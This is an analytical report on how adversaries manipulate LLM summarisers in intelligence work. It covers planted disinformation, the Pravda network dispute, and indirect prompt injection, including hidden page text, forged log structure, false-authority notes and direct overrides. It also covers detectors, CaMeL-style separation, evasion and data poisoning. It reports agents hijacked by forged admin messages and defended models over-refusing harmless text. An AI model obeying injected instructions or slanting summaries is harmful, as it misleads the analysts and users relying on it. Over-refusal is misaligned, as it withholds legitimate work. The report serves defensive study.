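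A more promising remedy is to remove the copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and gave the model only one report from each group of detected copies. Without this filter, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67 per cent of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9 per cent when the copies were verbatim, 14 per cent when an LLM had reworded them, and 34 per cent when the rewording included invented details. The filter also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama.

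Software that looks for shared runs of words linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of 600 LLM rewrites, so the researchers looked for rewrites by comparing the names of people and places in the articles. A reporter who has done separate work usually mentions some that an earlier article lacks, whereas a rewrite keeps the same ones. This method distinguished rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, but it recognised only 17 per cent of ordinary articles that drew on a common source. Metales and colleagues describe collusion, in which outlets agree on a false claim and write it up separately, as an open problem. The scripted officers are an example of collusion.

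### Imitated authority and empty subjects

An opponent can also make false material look as if it came from a respected source. In *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, Lautman relays Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans by the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American, British and EU sanctions. The plans include imitations of Wikipedia, fake think tanks that reuse genuine academic research, and reference sites designed for AI developers to scrape. One operation aimed at Germany called for more than 200,000 web pages. The documents are good evidence of intent, but they do not show that any model's answers changed.

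Reports on hacking groups are easy to imitate. Security companies and government agencies openly publish many of them in a standard style, and defenders increasingly use LLMs to extract their contents. A fake report can blame the wrong country or recommend a harmful change to a network. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study which concluded that people could not tell machine-written threat reports from genuine ones, whatever their background. Claims about a new threat are also difficult to check because there is no record to compare them with.

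Jia and colleagues therefore score each document by its links to other documents. An LLM judges whether a newer document continues the discussion in an older one, and if it does, the system counts this as a citation. The system then applies PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. PageRank gives a document a high score if other highly scored documents cite it. The system also lowers the scores of old documents and raises those of documents by authors with a good record. To answer a question, it finds the most relevant passages and keeps those with the highest scores.

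On a standard set of questions, each with one to five poisoned documents, the method improved accuracy by about 10 to 15 per cent. The researchers also planted false reports and then asked five questions about real hacking groups. The reports that attributed the group Cozy Bear to China instead of Russia scored at most 0.31, while the Wikipedia article scored 0.92. The system answered four of the five questions correctly. It gave no answer to the fifth, about the purpose of a group called Scattered Spider, because the search returned only planted documents.

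The test had only five questions, most of them about groups with a long public record. The researchers assumed that the attacker did not know about the scoring. An attacker who knew could publish fake reports that build on each other, as the fake think tanks might. The method could also penalise the first genuine report of a new threat, since no later document has yet taken it up.

The unanswered question is an example of a data void, a subject that good sources hardly cover. If the only documents about a village are planted ones, a search will return them however well it ranks its results. Copy detection and credibility scores do not help either, because there is nothing better to choose instead. Subjects that interest an intelligence agency, such as which unit is in which village, are often data voids in the public record.

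### Scoring sources by how informatively they agree

When some good sources do exist, a summariser can compare sources with one another. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposed a method that requires no known correct answers. To score one source, an LLM drafts a summary from other sources, splits it into single claims, and records whether each source supports, contradicts or does not address each claim. The program compares the source's positions with those of every other source, drops sources with low scores, and writes the final summary from the rest.

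Counting agreements would reward sources that give the same answer to everything. The method therefore subtracts the agreement that two sources would show by habit:

score = [same position on one claim] − [same position on two different claims].

Each bracket is 1 if the positions match and 0 if they don't, and the program averages the result over all claims and all the other sources. If two sources contradict every claim, they match on the same claim and on different claims, so their score is 1 − 1 = 0. If half the claims are true and two careful sources support the true ones and contradict the false ones, they always match on the same claim but only half the time on different claims, so they score about 0.5.

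Jiang and colleagues tested this on about 2,400 questions. Each had four accurate sources, one thin but correct source, and two with a wrong answer, one of which also contained a prompt injection. Ordinary LLM summaries gave the right answer 25 per cent of the time for one set of questions and 16 per cent for the other. Keeping only the claims that most sources supported raised both figures to about 38 per cent. The new method reached 72 and 77 per cent and cost about seven cents per question. Because every question included both a prompt injection and a plain falsehood, we cannot tell from the results how much of the gain came from resisting deceptive content.

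Accurate sources were also in the majority. In another test, the researchers added four sources that contradicted every claim. Majority-based scoring rewarded them, while the new method gave them scores near zero. But an opponent planting a false story would have all his sources support the same claims and contradict the same others.

Suppose five planted sources take the wrong position on every claim and three genuine ones take the right position, with half the claims true. Each planted source scores 0.5 against its four allies and −0.5 against the three genuine sources, an average of about 0.07. Each genuine source averages about −0.21. The researchers' cut-off was 0.06, so the program would keep all five planted sources and drop the genuine ones. Their mathematical guarantees do not cover this case, because they assume that sources' positions are independent of each other once the truth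 of the claim is fixed, and that the other sources are informative on average.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected planting is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publishes millions of articles a year. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that the network then had about 150 sites, which collected material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and wrote nothing original. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned that the sites seemed intended for AI models rather than human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

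According to the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard questioned ten leading chatbots in March 2025 about 15 false stories the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the falsehoods in 33 per cent of answers. Another entry in the database quotes NewsGuard's statement that 3.6 million articles from 2024 "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". A test of 15 stories cannot support that claim, and the 3.6 million figure counts what the network published, not what the chatbots used. A chatbot can also find a page through live search without having learned it in training. Carl Miller's *AI Manipulation* treats targeting live search and targeting training as different attacks, and planting pages on the live web, the first of these, matches deceptive content.

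Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published the main reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in October 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used it to support the claim. Nearly all the Pravda citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered.

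Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found nothing better, and that there was little evidence of successful grooming. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own 416 answers come from 13 questions on a single day, so they are much weaker evidence than answers to 416 different questions would be.

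The two explanations are also compatible. A data void explains why a chatbot cites a poor source, but not how the source got there. An opponent can look for neglected subjects and publish on them. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. Their reassurance applies mainly to the public, who seldom ask about obscure details, whereas intelligence analysts ask about them every day.

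Newer tests fit this reading. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than search engines did, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often. NewsGuard had fact-checked all the stories, and each had spread on both websites and social media, so there was material on both sides.

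The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets hardly covered. Its paper *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of 128 answers, counting answers that added a warning. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 per cent and Mistral in 48 per cent.

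One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Mistral was asked eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence to an unqualified yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, adding that every report it had found cited the ministry and that it could not find independent confirmation. When Mistral gave the unqualified yes, it also drew on Russian claims, but without noting that the reports had a single origin.

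GDI also tested blocking 191 sites on Claude. Blocked sites had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and blocking cut this to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 out of 34. The sample is too small to settle whether blocking affects agreement, and the same claims may also have been available on unlisted sites.

Two other studies had intermediate results. The British think tank Demos tested five models, including small, older ones such as GPT-4.1 Mini, on 50 stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front organisation under Western sanctions. Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu* reports that 16.6 per cent of answers used the foundation's material in ways that could serve the propaganda, and 52 per cent rejected or rebutted it. The German broadcaster NDR found that the Pravda network's German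 site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, yet chatbots cited the network in answer to only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, so publishing many articles is evidently not enough to get a site cited often.

### Whether AI makes deception easier or harder

AI makes false evidence easier to produce. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, notes that few people have the skill to invent a role as a secret source and sustain the story. An LLM can supply the backstory, steady reports and forged documents, so a future fabricator like Curveball would need less talent. Mulligan also imagines a state that makes ten fake phone calls for every call of intelligence value. If a classifier could not tell the two apart, at most one in 11 of the calls it flagged would have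 intelligence value.

AI can also reduce the number of readers an opponent has to deceive. If ten analysts rely on one summariser, the neighbouring state has to get the call about leave past only one system. If that system uses an open-weight model, the state can download the model and test different scripts until one produces the summary it wants. It cannot run such tests on an analyst in another country.

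On the other hand, software can compare far more material than a person can. The officer's story has to fit everything else the agency has collected, including the brigade's fuel deliveries, satellite images of its barracks and the metadata of its soldiers' phones. An analyst who reads 200 items a day could easily miss that a soldier supposedly on leave rang home from the depot. In the NPR test, ChatGPT traced the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition to Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots had found him debunkings that existed only in Turkish.

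A summariser gains this advantage only if its designers built it to make the comparison. If it retrieves thirty passages about leave, it compares only those, and the call from the depot may not be among them. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger in intelligence work. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had tested AI agents for this work only under benign conditions. The studies also covered verification much less than collection and analysis.

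Comparison also requires at least one source that the opponent does not control. Mulligan argues that this will make human agents more valuable, since an agent inside the neighbouring army might know which calls are real without knowing what the callers discussed. He is making a case for his former profession, and he accepts that agents can also use AI to fabricate. If the neighbouring state has turned the agent and also scripts the phone calls, the agent's confirmation adds no independent evidence.

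## Instructions hidden in the source material

In a prompt injection, an opponent writes text to manipulate the LLM, whereas the officer who lied about leave wanted to mislead whoever read the summary. Suppose the summariser collects local news pages from the neighbouring state, and one page contains an instruction in white text on a white background, which human visitors don't see. It directs any program summarising the page to describe traffic near the border as routine. If the LLM follows it, the opponent has influenced the summary the analyst receives, even though everything visible on the page may be true.

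### One stream of text

The program that runs the LLM joins the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's question and the thirty retrieved passages, and gives them to the model as a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give more weight to the instructions and the question than to the passages. But this is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the program prevents a sentence in a retrieved passage from affecting the output the way a sentence in the analyst's question would.

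Databases have a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and poorly written programs pasted the text into a command that the database then ran. Engineers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. An LLM has no separate channel for data. It is useful because it acts on requests in ordinary language, and attackers can write such requests too.

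*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) traces prompt injection to two earlier papers. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) described the direct form, in which a user types a message that makes the model drop its developer's instructions. Greshake and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker puts the message in material that the system will retrieve later. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this early work already demonstrated data theft and control of connected software. Indirect injection is the main threat to an intelligence summariser, because an opponent with no access to the system can carry it out by writing something the system will collect.

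Instructions can be hidden in a web page's code, much of which never appears on screen. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) built about 140 pairs of simple pages that differed only in a hidden instruction. They gave two models both the code and the visible text of each page and asked for a one-paragraph summary. By their own assessment, the instruction changed 29 per cent of the summaries from Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 16 per cent of those from Google's smaller Gemma 9B. Some changes were obvious, such as a summary in the voice of a pirate, but an instruction to play down a troop movement would leave no such clue.

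Giving the model only the visible text would remove many of these hiding places. That doesn't help with phone calls, because an officer on a monitored line can read an instruction aloud and the speech model will transcribe it.

### The security-log study

Computer security teams face a very similar problem when they use LLMs to read logs, the records that servers keep of incoming requests. Whoever sends a request chooses much of the text in its log entry, including the web address and the attempted username. An intruder can therefore put a message to the LLM in the same request that probes for a weakness, and the server will record both.

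Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They tried four kinds of hidden message:

- A direct override tells the model to disregard its instructions.
- A false claim of authority presents the message as a note from an administrator.
- Forged structure imitates the end of the log entry and adds a verdict.
- A disguised message looks like encoded data.

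The model had three tasks: labelling each entry as benign or malicious, summarising it, and recommending a response. It did each task with no defence and with each of three defences. The first defence wrapped each field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases. The third kept the tags but, instead of using the filter, restricted the output to a few fixed wordings.

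This made 48 combinations of attack, defence and task. For each, the researchers generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded an intrusion, and added the hidden message to one field in each of those 120. An attack succeeded if the summary followed the hidden message, left out the intrusion, or ended by calling the activity harmless when the entry showed otherwise. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

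| Hidden message | No defence | Tags | Tags and phrase filter | Tags and fixed wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 38% | 31% | 19% | 16% |

The main figures have a margin of error of about seven to nine percentage points. Because the disguised messages never worked, they also serve as a control, showing that the undefended model rarely left out an intrusion on its own and that the forged structure caused the 96 per cent figure.

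Across all three tasks, the attacks' average success rate fell from 27 per cent with no defence to 17 per cent with tags, 13 per cent with the phrase filter and 12 per cent with fixed wordings. These averages make the defences look better than they are because they include two kinds of message that hardly worked. An opponent would choose the most effective kind, and against that kind the summariser failed 96 per cent of the time with no defence, 75 per cent with tags, 35 per cent with the filter and 38 per cent with fixed wordings. Combining the filter with fixed wordings might work better, but Pandey and Bhujang did not test this.

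Summarising was the most vulnerable task under every defence. Without any defence, the average attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time on summaries and 21 per cent on each of the other tasks. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since an attack on a label succeeded only if the label was plainly wrong, while an attack on a summary only had to soften its account of the intrusion. Pandey and Bhujang also suggest that summarising is more vulnerable because, unlike labelling, it involves many decisions about which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express uncertainty, and a hidden message can influence any of them.

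They found no explicit verdict of "benign" in the summaries that the forged structure had distorted, so a monitor searching for such verdicts would have missed nearly all of those summaries. That finding looks doubtful, because the one distorted summary they print describes the entry as classified benign. But such a monitor would still miss a summary that omits the intrusion.

The study tested one model on artificial logs, with an attacker who could not adjust the message after seeing the result. Such findings also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulator from earlier published results, and it predicted that direct overrides would get 92 per cent of malicious entries past the undefended classifier. The real model let none through, probably because developers had trained it against that well-known wording.

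### Rates for stronger models

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the largest independent test of stronger models in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They ran a public contest with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of 2025. To win, an attack usually had to make the model take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

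In one scenario that resembles intelligence summarising, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email instructs the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user receives an ordinary-looking summary that omits the deadline.

Attackers in the contest could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The researchers therefore describe the attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks made in a single step. But even the strongest model failed in 13 of 37 scenarios, because a low success rate per attempt still let some attacks through over thousands of attempts.

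Newer models do better on the same kind of test. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) re-ran the contest's scenarios with an automated attacker and report a success rate below 4 per cent against GPT-5.6. They add that "robustness remains far from solved". TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average attack success rates between 2.94 and 3.77 per cent across OpenAI's indirect tests for the three versions of GPT-5.6. Direct attacks on the Sol version succeeded only about 0.05 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection, but also reports that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. That finding comes from a different test, but false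 authority was one of the two attacks that worked best on the security logs.

Attacks succeeded much more often in other tests. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, reports a success rate of 19.6 per cent when an AI judged the results and 15.4 per cent when automatic checks were used. In tests by Han and colleagues, an attacker who could read the user's earlier conversation with the model succeeded between 11 and 41 per cent of the time against four open-weight models. An agency that wants to keep its data on its own computers may well choose an open-weight model.

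Safeguards outside the model account for some of the differences. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8, working as a browser agent, in 31.5 per cent of attempts without these safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. A low rate can also result from how the test was run. *INFUSE* reports a rate of 3.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but warns against reading this as robustness, because a cost limit cut the model's runs short.

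Nearly all of these tests measure actions, such as sending data or running a command, so they are weaker evidence about slanted summaries. An evaluator can easily check whether a model sent a file, but has to judge whether a summary understates a troop movement.

### Why a low rate is not enough

If each document succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n documents succeeds is

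1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 1 per cent per document and 300 documents, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent.

| Success rate per document | Documents for a 50% chance of at least one success | Documents for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (forged structure against fixed wordings) | 2 | 7 |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect tests) | 19 | 78 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest) | 139 | 598 |
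| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

If the model improves tenfold, the opponent therefore needs about ten times as many documents. That may not be much of an obstacle to a state that can use software to write them.

Real attempts are not fully independent. If the opponent sends 300 copies of one text, they will mostly fail or succeed together, and the chance of any success stays close to 1 per cent. Varied attempts fit the formula better. In the contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of ideas that worked.

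Rehearsing attacks can help an opponent more than sending many of them. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had first worked on, at least half worked again. An opponent who rehearses in private, as he could with scripted phone calls, can send only the text that worked, and his success rate in use will be far above the published 0.5 per cent. He may not need to rehearse on the model he is attacking. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, and one family of nearly identical texts worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

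The agency has several advantages. A document counts as an attempt only if it gets through triage and retrieval to the LLM. The opponent must also succeed at the right time, since a distorted summary in March does not hide a troop movement in October. He normally can't see the summary, so he can't use it to adjust his next message. Attackers who do get replies can succeed more often by persisting. VentureBeat reports that the security company Promptfoo tested GPT-5.2 with jailbreaks, in which users try to obtain forbidden answers from a model. The success rate rose from 4.3 to 78.5 per cent when the tester could continue over several turns.

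Failed attempts also leave evidence. If 1 per cent of injections succeed, the agency's archive will hold about 99 failed ones for each success. An analyst who finds them learns that someone is targeting the summariser, and their wording may reveal what the opponent wants to hide.

### Marking the untrusted text

The easiest defence to add is to mark the retrieved passages and tell the model that anything inside the marks is data. Phan and colleagues tested this with three open-weight models that answered questions from short passages containing an injected task. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded on average between 70 and 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Marking the passages only reduced the average success rate to between 57 and 74 per cent. Repeating the user's question after the passages worked better, reducing the rate to between 29 and 62 per cent.

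The results are poor because the notice about untrusted data is in the same input as the injected instruction, and the two compete for influence on the model. An attacker can also imitate the marks. The forged structure in the security logs did this, and tags reduced its success rate only from 96 to 75 per cent.

### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also strengthen the learned tendency. In what OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy, each part of the input has a rank based on its source. Developers train the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict, so an analyst's request should outrank anything in a retrieved passage.

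Wallace and colleagues produced training examples by having a model called GPT-Red attack other models. GPT-Red receives a task that another model is working on and may alter one piece of outside material, such as a web page or an email. It can test drafts on the defending model before submitting one. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful action, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes its original task. Both models are then trained on these rewards, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI used the resulting attacks in training GPT-5.6.

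The gains depend on how hard the test is, and a model that resists every known attack can still fail often against new ones. The researchers replayed the human attacks from the contest against GPT-5.6, and none succeeded. They also tested it on GPT-Red's strongest attacks and on whole categories of task, all of which they had held back, and it resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the time.

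GPT-Red also succeeded against a working system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It forged data to make its message appear to come from an administrator, and the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. This was the same false-authority attack, in a setting GPT-Red had not trained on.

Training a model to resist hidden instructions can also make it refuse harmless text. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with two published defences, StruQ and SecAlign, by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On one set of questions, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6 per cent of the questions placed first and 90 per cent of those placed second. Before the training, it had refused 4 per cent of those placed second. The attack usually came late in the prompt in the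 training examples, so the models had apparently learned to reject late text.

A second question added to a prompt looks much like an injected task, so some of these refusals may be what the training was meant to produce. Still, if the model tends to disregard late text, a summariser that reads thirty passages in a row may omit a genuine report because it comes near the end. Li and colleagues tested older and smaller models than today's leading ones and did not test summarising.

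### Detectors and relevance filters

A detector is a separate program that reads each passage before the LLM does and removes anything resembling an injection. Li and colleagues found that five such detectors also rely on surface features. They tested the detectors on ordinary harmless prompts and on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. LakeraGuard wrongly rejected 9 per cent of the ordinary prompts and 59 per cent of those with trigger words, while ProtectAI's detector rejected 14 and 54 per cent. Meta's PromptGuard 2 did much better, rejecting 7 and 12 per cent.

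The trigger words explain only part of this. When the researchers deleted them from the same 113 prompts, ProtectAI's detector still rejected 24 per cent and LakeraGuard 48 per cent.

Military traffic is hard for such a detector to classify, because an officer who cancels an earlier order and issues a new one uses much the same words as a direct override. Even at the 14 per cent error rate for ordinary text, a detector would wrongly remove about four out of thirty passages. If it sent flagged passages to an analyst instead, most would be false alarms, since real injections are rare.

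The strongest trained detector that Phan and colleagues tested reduced the success rate of injections to zero. But when an injection led gradually from the subject of the passage to the injected task, the models answered only 4 to 18 per cent of users' questions correctly, because the detector had discarded the text that contained the answer. An opponent who could get an injection into the same document as a report he disliked might therefore cause the detector to delete the report.

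Phan and colleagues' own method, MINE, does not look for attacks. It keeps the sentences that best match the user's question and also resemble one another. For any set of sentences, the program computes

score = −½ log(1 − s²) − 0.4 × V,

where s is the similarity between the question and the average of the kept sentences, and V is how widely those sentences differ in meaning. The program searches for a set with a high score and passes only those sentences to the LLM. An injected task about something unrelated lowers s and raises V, so the program tends to drop it.

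Average attack success stayed below 2 per cent for all three models. When the attacker knew the method and wrote injections on the same subject as the document, success rose to about 5 per cent on short documents and 23 per cent on documents of about 4,000 words.

That attacker is the realistic one for intelligence work. A hidden instruction to describe the 4th Brigade's movements as routine would match an analyst's question about the brigade. The filter would also cause omissions: if the question concerned troop movements, it would probably drop the officer's remark about the hospital sending its patients home. And if an analyst asks only what is new in the batch, the filter has little to match against.

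### Separating planning from reading

All the defences so far reduce the chance that the model follows an injected instruction. Because some attacks worked on many models, Dziemian and colleagues concluded that training alone will not be enough. They called for designs that isolate untrusted input from the part of the system that decides what to do.

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two LLMs. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. The other reads the untrusted text and returns pieces of information, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the steps, records where each piece of information came from, and refuses any step that breaks rules written in advance. In the designers' tests, this system completed somewhat fewer tasks than an unprotected one.

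Suppose an analyst asks the system to summarise the week's reports on the 4th Brigade and email the summary to the border desk. The planning LLM sets three steps: search, summarise and send. One retrieved web page contains an instruction to send the file to an outside address. The software takes the address from the analyst's request, so it sends the summary to the border desk whatever the reading LLM returns. The protection does not depend on the model recognising the attack, so an attacker is no more likely to succeed in 300 attempts than in one, provided that the rules are right and the software has no bugs.

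Separation solves much of the prompt injection problem for actions and helps contain attacks on the system as a whole. It does not stop injected instructions from slanting a summary, because a summary has to depend on what the sources contain. If the web page tells the reading LLM to describe the brigade's movements as routine, every step proceeds as planned, no rule about permitted actions is broken, and the border desk receives a slanted summary from the correct sender.

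In their security-log study, Pandey and Bhujang assumed a model that could not run commands, use tools or alter records, so an injection could not trigger a forbidden action. Forged structure still distorted 96 per cent of the summaries produced without defences.

Designers can limit the distortion by having the LLM read each passage separately and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as unit, place, date and a choice of certainty levels. Another model would then write the summary from the thirty forms. An injection in passage 17 could falsify the form for that passage, but it could not change how the model reads the other 29. At worst, the injection would do as much damage as one false report, which the agency already has to guard against. This works only if the fields don't allow free text, which could carry the injected instruction to the model that writes the summary. Fixed fields lose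 information that the designers did not expect, such as the remark about the hospital.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend showing analysts which field each piece of text came from and requiring the model to cite the fields behind any verdict that something is harmless. An analyst could then see that "routine" is based on a line the sender wrote. But if a summary leaves out the movement altogether, the analyst has no citation to check.

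## Altered inputs and poisoned training data

The triage classifier in the border example follows no instructions, so prompt injection cannot affect it, but an opponent can still exploit what it learned in training. In evasion, he alters an input so that a trained model misreads it, for example by misspelling "ammunition" in a way that a fellow officer understands but the classifier does not. In data poisoning, he plants material in the training data so that the model learns something false or acquires a hidden behaviour.

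NIST's taxonomy of such attacks, set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts them by the stage at which they occur, what the attacker must control and the attacker's goal.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker must control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After training | Inputs the model reads | Wrong output on the altered inputs |
| Availability poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Worse output on everything |
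| Targeted poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Wrong output on a few chosen inputs |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then use | Part of the training data and some later inputs | Wrong output when a trigger appears |

The taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection separately, under generative AI, and leaves out errors that occur without an attacker. It also distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the model's parameters and training data, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and see the results.

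### Evasion as a search

The attacker looks for the small change that makes the model most wrong:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all permitted δ.

Here x is the original input (such as a satellite image), y is its correct label, f is the model, δ is the change, and L measures the model's error. A change is usually "permitted" if a person would still see the same thing. For an image, the rule might be that no pixel changes by more than 1 per cent of full brightness.

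Such small changes can matter because their effects can add up. Suppose a model scores an image of one million pixels by multiplying each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adding up the results. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00001, but together they lower it by 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the score by about 0.01.

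Neural networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly linearly over very small changes. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) lists this near-linearity as one of several proposed explanations. A white-box attacker can compute which way to move each pixel. The attacker takes a small step, moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back inside it, and repeats.

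### Images, speech and text

Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who made a model misread road signs by attaching black and white stickers, and others who misled face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Researchers have also altered a recording so slightly that it sounded almost the same, but a speech-recognition model transcribed it as whatever text they chose. An attack like this on an intercepted call would corrupt the transcript.

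Text is harder to alter because a word cannot change by 1 per cent and the new message has to keep its meaning, but it is still possible. Researchers showed in 2004 that spam filters could be evaded, and a more recent attack got past a chatbot's safeguards by drawing a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters.

### Pushing a document down the ranking

Many search programs use an LLM to turn each document and question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, hid documents from such programs by adding ten tokens to each one, without knowing the question or the search model. They assumed only the access of an ordinary user who can edit a page or post a reply.

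The method first has an LLM write several questions that the document might answer. Using the attacker's own model, it then chooses tokens to add that make the document less similar to the closest of these questions. It rewrites the questions to bring them closer to the document again, then repeats these last two steps. The process took about 23 seconds per document.

Li and colleagues tested seven search models on questions about economics, psychology, biology and robotics. Before the attack, the models placed between 33 and 44 per cent of the correct documents in their top 50. The attack cut the worst-affected model's share from 44 to 38 per cent, and the others' by between 0.4 and 4.2 percentage points. Most of the correct documents in the top 50 would therefore have stayed there. The damage was greater on some subjects, and on robotics the worst-affected model lost more than a third of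 the correct documents from its top 25.

Even a modest effect matters if it pushes a message out of the thirty passages the LLM reads. Most defences inspect the documents a search returns, so they never examine one that has been hidden from it. Reordering the results with a second model did not prevent the losses, because that model works only on documents the search has already picked. Filters for improbable strings of words were also insufficient.

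An opponent can also try to get a planted document to the top of the search results. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) examines a filter that keeps a document out of the search index if it would come up for too many test questions. The simplest attack, a document that repeats the target question, got past the filter for 50.6 per cent of 10,200 questions. It succeeded for 61 per cent of questions on the fringes of the collection and 38 per cent of more central ones, because a document on an unusual subject comes up for few test questions. For the remaining questions, a slight shift in the document's embedding was enough to get past the filter, although an attacker would still have to find text that produces that shift.

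### Why an attack on one model works on another

An attacker who cannot see inside the target model can build or download a substitute, prepare the altered input against the substitute, and then use that input on the real target. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers got past the email filter of the security company Proofpoint in this way.

Attacks transfer between models because models trained for the same task on similar data learn to divide inputs in similar ways. They also learn the same incidental patterns, which help predict the label but mean nothing to a person. In document search, any good model gives texts on the same subject similar embeddings, so tokens that move a document away from that group in one model tend to do so in others.

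*Someone Hid It!* suggests that related models share more weaknesses. The worst-affected search model came from the same generation of the Qwen family as the substitute model. But a newer Qwen model was hardly affected, and Li and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it to resist added text.

Keeping a model secret therefore gives an agency only partial protection, and an open-weight model is not secret at all. A classifier trained on the agency's own secret labels is harder to imitate, unless those labels reflect patterns that are easy to guess.

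### Laboratory figures and real conditions

Researchers often give the attacker full knowledge of the model to find its worst-case performance. Black-box methods can succeed with fewer than 1,000 trial inputs, but most require the model's answers, which the neighbouring state normally cannot see.

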